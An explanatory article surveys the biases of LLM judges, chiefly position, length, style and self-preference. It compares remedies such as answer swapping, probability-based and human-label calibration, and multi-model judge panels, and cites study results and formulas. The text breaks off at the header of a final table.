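# Reducing bias in LLM judges: answer swapping, calibration, judge panels and fine-tuned judges

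## What biases do LLM judges have, and how are they measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, most often the answers of other language models. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. The judge writes a verdict, usually with a short explanation, and a program extracts the verdict. Researchers adopted the method because open-ended questions have no answer key and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the method and introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that later work on judges still uses.

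LLM judges work in two main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers in one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it rates one answer alone, often against a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, so comparing ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, while scoring each answer alone takes ten calls. But single scores can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to drift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. Single scores can also depend on order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a rubric shifts scores enough to change which answers rank highest.

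Leaderboards use LLM judges' verdicts to rank models. Developers use them to pick the best of several drafts and to train reward models, with the judge's preferences replacing human ones. Biased verdicts can therefore put a model in the wrong place on a leaderboard or pass the bias on to models trained on them.

### Position, length, style and self-preference

In this literature, a bias is a systematic influence on the verdict from something that should be irrelevant. Incompetence is a separate problem. For example, when GPT-4 judged answers to ten maths questions in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, though in one case it could solve the problem when asked directly.

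Position bias is a preference for an answer based on its position in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserting a reworded copy of the list, which added words but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

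Style bias is a preference for certain formatting, such as markdown headings and bullets, over the same content in plain prose. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of its model family. It is the hardest of these biases to measure, because researchers can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion from these results.

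Length and style biases can be measured more cleanly with pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 such pairs for each bias and gave them to five judges. The score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the suspect feature minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to +1, and zero means no net preference. In the length pairs, the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other and added no new facts.

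| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Soumik had two people judge 30 of the style pairs to check whether markdown really is easier to read. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The gap is wide, although two annotators is a very small number.

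The results in the length column seem to conflict with those of a much larger study. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). However, it used a single prompt and ordinary MT-Bench pairs, in which quality varies along with length. A judge could show almost no correlation on those pairs and still favor a padded answer when the content is otherwise the same.

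### Measures of consistency and agreement

To measure position bias, researchers run each pair twice, with the answers exchanged the second time. (Judging in both orders is also a remedy.) Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same answer wins, or the judge declares a tie, both times. The flip rate is the share on which the verdict changes:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[v_i^{12}\neq v_i^{21}\right]$$

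Here $v_i^{12}$ and $v_i^{21}$ are the judge's verdicts on pair $i$ in the two orders, each given as the winning answer rather than its position.

Human agreement is the share of verdicts that match those of human raters. Zheng and colleagues put it at over 80% for GPT-4, about the rate at which humans agreed with one another. But two raters who pick labels at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

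$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which luck alone would make them agree, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a human agree on 85% of items. If each uses the two labels equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If each chooses the first label 90% of the time, $p_e$ rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.17.

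RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, is an extreme case. Its standard loader always puts the preferred answer first, so the human label never varies. Chance agreement ($p_e$) then equals observed agreement ($p_o$), and every judge gets a kappa of zero, however good it is. Norman and colleagues obtained kappas from 0.62 to 0.90 with the order shuffled.

An agreement rate of 85% on MT-Bench reportedly corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance does not explain the whole drop, since with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement rate leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa presumably includes them, and judges and people disagree most easily on ties. A raw agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels it includes and how common each one is.

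### Why a flip does not prove position bias

Randomness in a judge's answers can also cause flips. If a judge has no slot preference and picks a given answer with probability $q$ wherever it appears, then over two independent calls it contradicts itself with probability $2q(1-q)$, which peaks at 50% when $q$ is one half. So on pairs where the judge names a winner both times, a flip rate of 30% or 40% could come from noise alone, but a rate clearly above 50% could not. A judge that always picks the first slot flips on every pair.

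This kind of noise occurs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) sent identical prompts to two judges ten times and found that verdicts on individual items changed. Swapping the order of the answers made no statistically detectable difference to the flip rates, and the same candidate model won all ten runs in either order. However, one candidate was clearly stronger, so the test could have missed a position effect on answers closer in quality.

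The remedy is to repeat the same order as well as the swapped one. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (not Soumik's paper, despite the shared title), did this with 15 judges and defined separate measures for the separate questions:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of repeated runs of one prompt that return the most common verdict, averaged over prompts. With three runs and two options, a coin toss already scores 0.75 on average, so the informative range is narrow.
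- **Position consistency** is the measure defined above.
- **Preference fairness** gives the direction of the lean, from −1 (every pair flips towards the first slot) to +1 (every pair flips towards the second). For pairs their formula simplifies to the share of flips towards the second slot minus the share towards the first.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was sensitive to answer order on individual pairs but had almost no overall preference for either position. Its repetition stability was 0.97, so two runs in the same order would disagree roughly 6% of the time. Its position consistency was 0.82, so swapping the answers changed 18% of verdicts, about three times as many as repetition alone would change. Its preference fairness was 0.02 because the changed verdicts favored each position almost equally.

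Repeating a comparison without swapping the answers can hide position bias. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest self-agreement (0.992) but also the strongest net lean towards one answer position (0.192, where zero means no lean).

### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

Early measurements found large position biases. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first on 75.0% of pairs and whichever came second on none. Part of this was a bias towards the name "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the experimenters renamed the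 assistants. The test was deliberately hard, and even a person could not always have told the answers apart.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges of chatbot answers to 80 questions. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions for the open chatbot Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT, a close match, and on 5.0% for Vicuna against the weaker Alpaca-13B. ChatGPT changed its verdict on 82.5% and 52.5% respectively. It gave Vicuna a win rate over ChatGPT of 2.5% when Vicuna's answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Both judges were affected by the order even though the prompt told them not to let it influence their judgment.

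The contrast between 46.3% and 5.0% is probably the most useful result of that period because it shows that order matters when the answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across their judges, whose consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 to 0.82. Prompt length had only a very weak effect. Some of their correlation between quality gap and consistency comes from how they estimate the gap. They use win rates and count flipped verdicts as ties, so the gap shrinks wherever flips are common. Wang's comparison of a strong and a weak opponent does not have that problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

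### Why the 2026 figures seem to conflict

Soumik put the same text in both slots and found a net position preference of at most 0.04 for all five judges. Soumik calls position bias negligible in these models and suggests better instruction tuning as the reason. In a benchmark by @LechMazur (2026), judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median judge changed its pick when the order was swapped in 45% of the pairs where it named a winner. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%.

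Identical text is an easy test of position bias when the judge can answer "tie", because it can recognise that nothing differs. Zheng and colleagues report that their 2023 judges always returned a tie for identical answers, but the same judges reversed their verdicts on a third or more of the near-identical pairs when the order was swapped. A position-bias score near zero on identical text is therefore weak evidence that the bias has gone away.

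The two stories in each pair of Mazur's test differ enough to give the judge some reason to choose, but neither is much better. The flip rate counts only decisive pairs, so a judge that often ties can still look bad if it flips on the few that remain. The median flip rate of 45% is close to what tossing a coin would give. A noisy judge with no slot preference would flip at most 50% of the time, so GPT-5.4's 66% suggests real position bias. The same model flipped on only 11.4% of ordinary MT-Bench pairs when Norman and colleagues tested it with its reasoning switched off.

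*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 40 comparisons of identical text, and all three declared a tie every time. The models then compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met exactly the same checklist of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B did so on 32, but on another 27 it chose the same answer in both orders, which reflects a preference about content rather than position bias. Qwen2.5-32B mostly declared ties, though on 21 pairs it declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, and on 5 it chose the same position in both orders. A single flip rate would not distinguish these behaviours.

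Judges can recognize equally good answers when they have a definite criterion. In a separate test, Usami and colleagues showed three larger models 96 pairs of short programs and asked which program in each pair was correct on more inputs. The programs in each pair were written differently but were equivalent on every permitted input. All three models called every pair a tie in both orders. The programs were simple, however, and judges have no such criterion for a question like "which story is better?"

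Most practical judging falls between these extremes. Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges for flips and found a mean rate of 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose harder items have objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on about 2% of JudgeBench items. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements. Their mean flip rate was 31.4%, and the lowest rate for any judge was 24.4%.

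The direction of position bias, like its size, can vary between tests of the same model. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in Zheng's test and the second in Wang's, in the same year. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but favoured the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). There, it chose the second slot in both orders on 273 summary comparisons and the first slot in both orders on 27. A correction estimated on one task could therefore worsen the bias on another.

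## What does judging in both orders fix, and what does calibration add?

The obvious remedy for position bias is to let each answer stand in both positions. There are three common ways to do it:

- **Swap-and-tie.** Run the judge with A first, then again with B first. If the same answer wins both times, record a win. Otherwise record a tie. Zheng and colleagues call this the conservative option and used it in their own experiments.
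- **Swap-and-average.** Make the same two calls, but ask for a score for each answer or a probability that it is better. Average each answer's two numbers and pick the higher.
- **Random ordering.** Toss a coin to decide which answer goes first, and make one call.

Comparing ten models on 80 questions takes 3,600 calls with random ordering and 7,200 with either swapping method.

Random ordering evens out the bias in the totals, but each verdict is still as biased as before. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rate was 2.5% in one order and 82.5% in the other, and random ordering would have brought it to about 42.5% over a large sample. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it is much less suitable for training data, where each verdict becomes a label. Developers who generate such labels have widely adopted answer swapping, according to *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey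 by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024).

Single-order calls can also support a correction afterwards. *DIAL* (2026) gives each answer a quality score $s$ and each judge one order effect $b$. In a model of this kind, when answer $i$ comes first, the judge prefers it to answer $j$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j+b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Setting $b$ to zero gives the preference without the order effect. The judge need not see any pair twice. If it compares A with B, B with C and C with A, the quality differences cancel around the loop, and whatever is left over comes from the order. The catch is that the order effect has to be the same for every pair.

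### A worked example

Swap-and-average relies on a similar assumption. Suppose answer A deserves 7.5 points and answer B deserves 7, and the judge adds one point to whichever answer comes first. A wins 8.5 to 7 when it comes first, and B wins 8 to 7.5 when it comes first. Swap-and-tie records a tie, but averaging gives A 8 and B 7.5, which restores the true half-point gap.

Now suppose that B gains three points from coming first, while A still gains one.

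| First-slot bonus | Scores with A first | Scores with B first | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A +1, B +1 | A 8.5, B 7 | A 7.5, B 8 | A 8.0, B 7.5 |
| A +1, B +3 | A 8.5, B 7 | A 7.5, B 10 | A 8.0, B 8.5 |

Averaging now picks the worse answer. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the two bonuses, the gap between the averages is

$$(s_A-s_B)+\frac{b_A-b_B}{2}$$

so averaging cancels the position effect only when it is equal for both answers. One way to get unequal bonuses is a capped scale, since an answer that already deserves 9.5 out of 10 can gain at most half a point. Swap-and-tie still records a tie in the second case. It misses the better answer but at least doesn't name the wrong one.

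Neither method does much to reduce a bias that favors the same answer in both positions. If the judge adds a point for length, the longer answer gets that point in both orders. In Soumik's tests, swap-and-tie moved the style-bias score by at most 0.06 and the length-bias score by at most 0.16, on the scale from −1 to +1.

### What ties hide

After swapping, a judge's measured agreement with humans depends heavily on how ties are treated. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of the 859 votes where both named a winner. Agreement fell to 66% over all 1,343 votes, where a verdict that flipped when the answers were swapped counted as a tie. The 85% figure therefore leaves out 484 votes, more than a third of the data, and the two figures imply that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of those. Human raters agreed with one another slightly less often,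 on 81% of decided votes and 63% of all votes.

It can also flatter a judge with a strong position bias. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with about 3,060 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots:

| Judge | Agreement on decided votes | Number of decided votes | Agreement on all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 1,944 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 1,567 | 54% |
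| Claude-v1 | 84% | 1,475 | 53% |

On decided votes, Claude-v1 is almost as good as GPT-4. The main difference is that it reaches a usable verdict less often.

Newer judges still have this problem, especially small ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs in both orders and found contradictory verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the two summaries in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Swap-and-tie would turn all 908 into ties, which removes the bias but leaves very little information about which summary was better.

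Some of the ties that swapping produces are only noise, because a judge's verdict can change between repeated runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in every run on only 76–82% of prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 92.5%.

A judge's confidence probably can't show which verdicts need a second call with the order swapped. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Between 24% and just over 45% of comparisons ended in a tie because the model's pick changed with the order. Ties were more common when the passages were closer in relevance, and the judges rarely chose the worse passage in both orders, so they seem to have missed the difference in relevance rather than got it backwards. Yet on about 75% of the tied pairs, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both of its contradictory verdicts.

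### When swap-and-tie helps

Soumik compared several strategies on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that match each benchmark's labels. The combined strategy uses swap-and-tie with a prompt that asks the judge to score five criteria and reason step by step.

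| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap-and-tie | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap-and-tie | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
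| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

Swap-and-tie helped every judge a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. Much of this difference comes from how the two benchmarks score ties. Swap-and-tie can change a verdict from a winner to a tie, but not from one winner to the other. So on MT-Bench, apart from noise between runs, it can gain only on pairs that humans also called ties. Humans called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties in a single order and 13% after swapping. On LLMBar every item has a right answer, so each new tie counts as an error.

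The LLMBar losses don't show that the second call made the judges worse at telling good answers from bad. If a tie earned half a point and every call named a winner, swap-and-tie would score exactly the average accuracy of the two orders. But an application that needs a winner also needs a rule for handling ties.

The MT-Bench gains from swapping alone are also uncertain. With 400 pairs, the test could reliably detect changes of about 4 to 5 points. Flash's gain of 4.7 is the only one in that range, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

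The combined strategy produced larger gains for some judges, including 11.5 points for Claude. Soumik's explanation is that the better prompt makes the two orders agree more often, so fewer verdicts become ties. The tie counts don't really support this. Claude's ties fell from 33% with plain swapping to 12% with the combined strategy, but Claude had already declared ties on 24% of pairs when judging in a single order, and step-by-step reasoning alone cut that to 4%. The other four judges had about as many ties with the combined strategy as with plain swapping, or slightly more. It seems more likely that reasoning made Claude less prone to declare ties.

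On LLMBar, reasoning in a single order matched or beat the plain prompt for all five judges, and it raised Claude's score from 74.0% to 87.0%.

### Using probabilities instead of verdicts

Swap-and-tie also discards how strongly the judge preferred each answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible verdict or score, and a program can take the weighted average instead of only the most likely one. If a judge gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 9, the usual output is 7 but the mean is 7.8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, pooling the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, even though a tie already earned half a point. Having the judge reason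 before scoring often reduced accuracy, because it concentrated the probabilities on one score. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Calibration without human labels

Wang and colleagues combined swap-and-average with two other steps in 2023. They called all three calibration, although the first two use no human labels.

The first step is to ask for evidence before scores. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't influence them. The second step is to run the judge $k$ times in each order, with enough randomness that the explanations differ, and average all the scores:

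$$CS_R=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^i+S_R^{\prime i}\right)$$

Here $S_R^i$ is the score of answer $R$ in the first position on run $i$, and $S_R^{\prime i}$ is its score in the second position. The answer with the higher average wins.

The third step sends the most contested items to people. Each of the $2k$ runs gives a win, a tie or a loss for the first model, and the entropy of these results measures how much they disagree:

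$$H=-\sum_{v\in\{\text{win, tie, loss}\}}p_v\log p_v$$

In this formula, $p_v$ is the share of runs with result $v$. Six identical results give an entropy of zero, while three wins and three losses give about 0.69. People then judge the items with the highest entropy.

Wang and colleagues tested each step on 80 questions, with the majority vote of three human annotators as the correct answer:

| Method with GPT-4 as judge | Accuracy | Cost |
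|---|---|---|
| Scores before explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| Evidence before scores | 56.5% | $2.00 |
| Three samples, one order | 58.7% | $3.19 |
| Six samples, one order | 60.9% | $6.38 |
| Three samples in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |
| The same, with people judging 20% of items | 73.8% | $23.10 |

The fair test of swapping compares the two methods that each cost $6.38. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4, or little more than one question out of 80, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT, which had a much stronger position bias. Most of GPT-4's improvement before human help came from asking for evidence first and taking more samples.

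The human step is less impressive than it looks, because the people who judged the contested items appear to be the same three annotators whose votes defined the correct answers. Those 16 items would then count as correct automatically. Sending 16 random items to the annotators would have raised accuracy to about 70%, so choosing items by entropy added roughly four points, or three questions.

Later work on rubrics supports the idea that balancing positions helps mainly with badly biased judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* averaged scores over ten balanced orderings of a five-point rubric. Compared with using one fixed order, this brought scores closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for the judges with the strongest position bias. The other four results were inconclusive.

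### Calibration against human labels

A judge that likes long answers will like them in either order, and no amount of swapping will reveal the mistake. Human labels can. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026), from October 2026, uses them to correct a judge's confidence after it has made its verdict. The method, CaLLM, works in four steps:

1. Ask the judge once how confident it is that the first answer is better.
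2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Subtract one embedding from the other and compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. On pairs with human labels, search for groups where the judge's confidence differs systematically from the human preference.
4. Adjust the confidence in those groups, and apply the same adjustments to new pairs.

Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the first answer whenever that answer is much longer, but people prefer it only 65% of the time. CaLLM should lower the confidence by about 15 points for pairs of this kind. Ordinary calibration applies one curve to all confidence values, so it can't treat long answers separately. Multicalibration, the technique behind CaLLM, aims for accurate confidence in many groups at once. To measure the bias for a group $g$, CaLLM's developers sort its pairs into bands of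 confidence, such as 70–80%, and take the largest gap between confidence and human preference:

$$\text{bias}_g=\max_{I}\left|\bar{y}_{g,I}-\bar{c}_{g,I}\right|$$

Here $\bar{c}_{g,I}$ is the judge's average confidence in the first answer over the group's pairs in band $I$, and $\bar{y}_{g,I}$ is the share of those pairs where people preferred the first answer. Taking the worst band stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

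The main tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets. CaLLM reduced the calibration error of the raw confidence on every dataset, though by very different amounts. The median reduction across datasets was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for answers from the judge's own model family. The amount of labelled data mattered a great deal, as the largest and smallest datasets show:

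| Dataset and bias | Raw error | Swap-and-average | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (73,900 pairs), position | 12.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| PKU, length | 22.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |
| MT-Bench (709 pairs), position | 15.9% | 14.3% | 13.4% |
| MT-Bench, length | 16.2% | 15.8% | 13.5% |
| MT-Bench, model family | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.9% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. It can change only when the adjustment moves the confidence across 50%, reversing the verdict. If the corrected confidence in the new winner is 60%, and that figure is accurate, the new verdict is right 60% of the time and the old one 40%. The paper proves that accuracy improves overall when the margins between new and old verdicts outweigh the remaining calibration error.

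On PKU, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, while two ordinary calibration methods with access to the same labels reached only 64%, so the embeddings account for most of the gain. They also make the result harder to interpret, because a model trained on embeddings and thousands of human choices may learn those particular raters' preferences as well as the judge's biases. The tests kept training and test prompts separate but drew both from the same dataset, so they don't show how well a correction would transfer to another kind of question.

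CaLLM can correct only errors that are detectable from the features it receives. When the researchers took embeddings from a smaller, separate model instead of the judge, the length error rose on all five datasets. Giving CaLLM position, length and model family as explicit inputs reduced the length error on PKU from 5.6% to 2.8%, but someone has to know about the bias in advance. CaLLM also uses human preferences as the ground truth, so if the raters favour padded answers too, it will preserve that bias or even strengthen it.

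## When does a panel of judges beat a single judge?

Swapping and calibration work on the verdicts of one judge. In a judge panel, several models assess the same item separately, and a program combines their verdicts by majority vote or by averaging their scores.

A majority vote can correct one judge's mistake when the other judges don't share it. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The majority is right when all three are right (34.3% of the time) or exactly two are (44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. With nine such judges, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. But if the judges all fail on the same items, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many judges vote.

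A panel also reduces the effect of self-preference. If one judge adds a point to answers from its own model family, averaging its scores with those of two judges from other families cuts the bonus to a third of a point. If all three judges favor their own families this way, each of those families gains a third of a point over any family with no judge on the panel.

### Three small models against GPT-4

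The best-known panel is PoLL ("Panel of LLM evaluators"). Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built it from three small models: Command R from Cohere (their employer), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. The panel took a majority vote when the judges marked answers right or wrong, and averaged their scores when they used a five-point scale, where three judges often produced no clear majority.

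In most of the tests, each judge saw a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. In another test, the judges compared chatbots' answers to 500 hard prompts, which produced a ranking of the chatbots. The last column below gives the Pearson correlation between this ranking and the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The other columns give agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

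| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, multi-step search | Bamboogle | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoLL | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.883 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.817 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.883 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – | 0.817 |

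The panel beat GPT-4 in every comparison that included both. It was also seven to eight times cheaper at 2024 prices. Its three models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

The panel's lead over GPT-4 on Natural Questions depends heavily on the prompt. With the original prompt, GPT-4 did worse than a program that simply searched the text for the reference answer (kappa 0.651). Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was checking answers against its own knowledge instead of the reference. When they told it not to overthink the task, its kappa rose to 0.725. The same prompt reduced GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509, which lowered the panel's to 0.699, below GPT-4's. Haiku's rose slightly, from 0.749 to 0.757.

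The gap between the judges on Arena is also smaller than it looks. The test ranked nine chatbots, which makes 36 pairs. Scores on Kendall's tau, a second measure of rank agreement, imply that PoLL put four of those pairs in the wrong order, Haiku five and GPT-4 six.

The evidence on favouritism is more encouraging for panels. On the multi-step HotpotQA questions, the gap between a judge's accuracy score for a model and the human annotators' score varied least across models for the PoLL panel, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and most for GPT-3.5, with 6.1. This variation matters because an error that is the same for every model doesn't change the ranking. On Bamboogle, each model that also served as a judge got its most generous marks from itself.

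These results don't show that panels remove position bias, because the question-answering tests had only one answer to judge, and in the Arena test the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether judges make mistakes independently. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for an event. The answer chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

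For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation $\phi$ between their errors. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If $k$ judges are equally variable and every pair has correlation $\phi$, the variance of their average is $(1+(k-1)\phi)/k$ times that of a single judge. For $n$ independent judges it would be $1/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

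$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)=9/4.128$, or about 2.2 independent votes.

The number of effective votes doesn't directly determine accuracy, so Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates on easy and hard items but erred independently. The table also includes a test on RewardBench pairs.

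| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did about as well as its best member on MNLI and worse on the other three datasets. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped.

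Some of these shared errors may come from disputable labels. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where human annotators disagreed most. But disputable labels can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different model families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges more alike, and the panel's accuracy on MNLI fell to 69.2%.

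### Do the two studies conflict?

Verga and colleagues reported results for every judge separately and mainly compared their panel, PoLL, with GPT-4. PoLL beat the best single judge in three columns of their results and lost to it in three, by at most 0.015, and it never finished lower than second. Kohli argues that panels don't beat single judges, but bases this on the inaccurate claim that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge.

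Kohli's panel also beat its average member. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. So both studies suggest that a panel is better than its typical member but often no better than its best one.

The size of the gap probably depends on how evenly matched the members are. PoLL's three judges were within 0.023 of one another on Natural Questions, so no strong judge was outvoted by much weaker ones. On SNLI, Kohli's best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. The tasks also differed, and checking an answer against a reference leaves less room for a shared misreading than deciding what a sentence implies.

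Finding the best judge also requires human labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI, where Claude scored 68.3%. Someone who had picked Claude based on its SNLI results would have scored 3.7 points lower on MNLI than the full panel. A panel is therefore most attractive when there are no labels for the task, because it reduces the risk of relying on a weak judge.

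Panels may also help less when their members are already strong. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where models rated debate speeches, pooling three weak judges improved the results by about 5 points, but pooling the strong judges had no effect.

### What happens when one member changes

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024, revised 2025), Gu, Jiang and colleagues ran their own test of common fixes. They measured how often judges agreed with humans on 2,553 pairs of answers, each shown in both orders, and used another 80 pairs to test for six biases other than position. In the length test, for example, a judge scored a point when it chose the correct answer despite the length bias.

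They tried two panels. Both contained GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the third member was either Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

| Judge or panel | Human agreement | Position consistency | Length test (34 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
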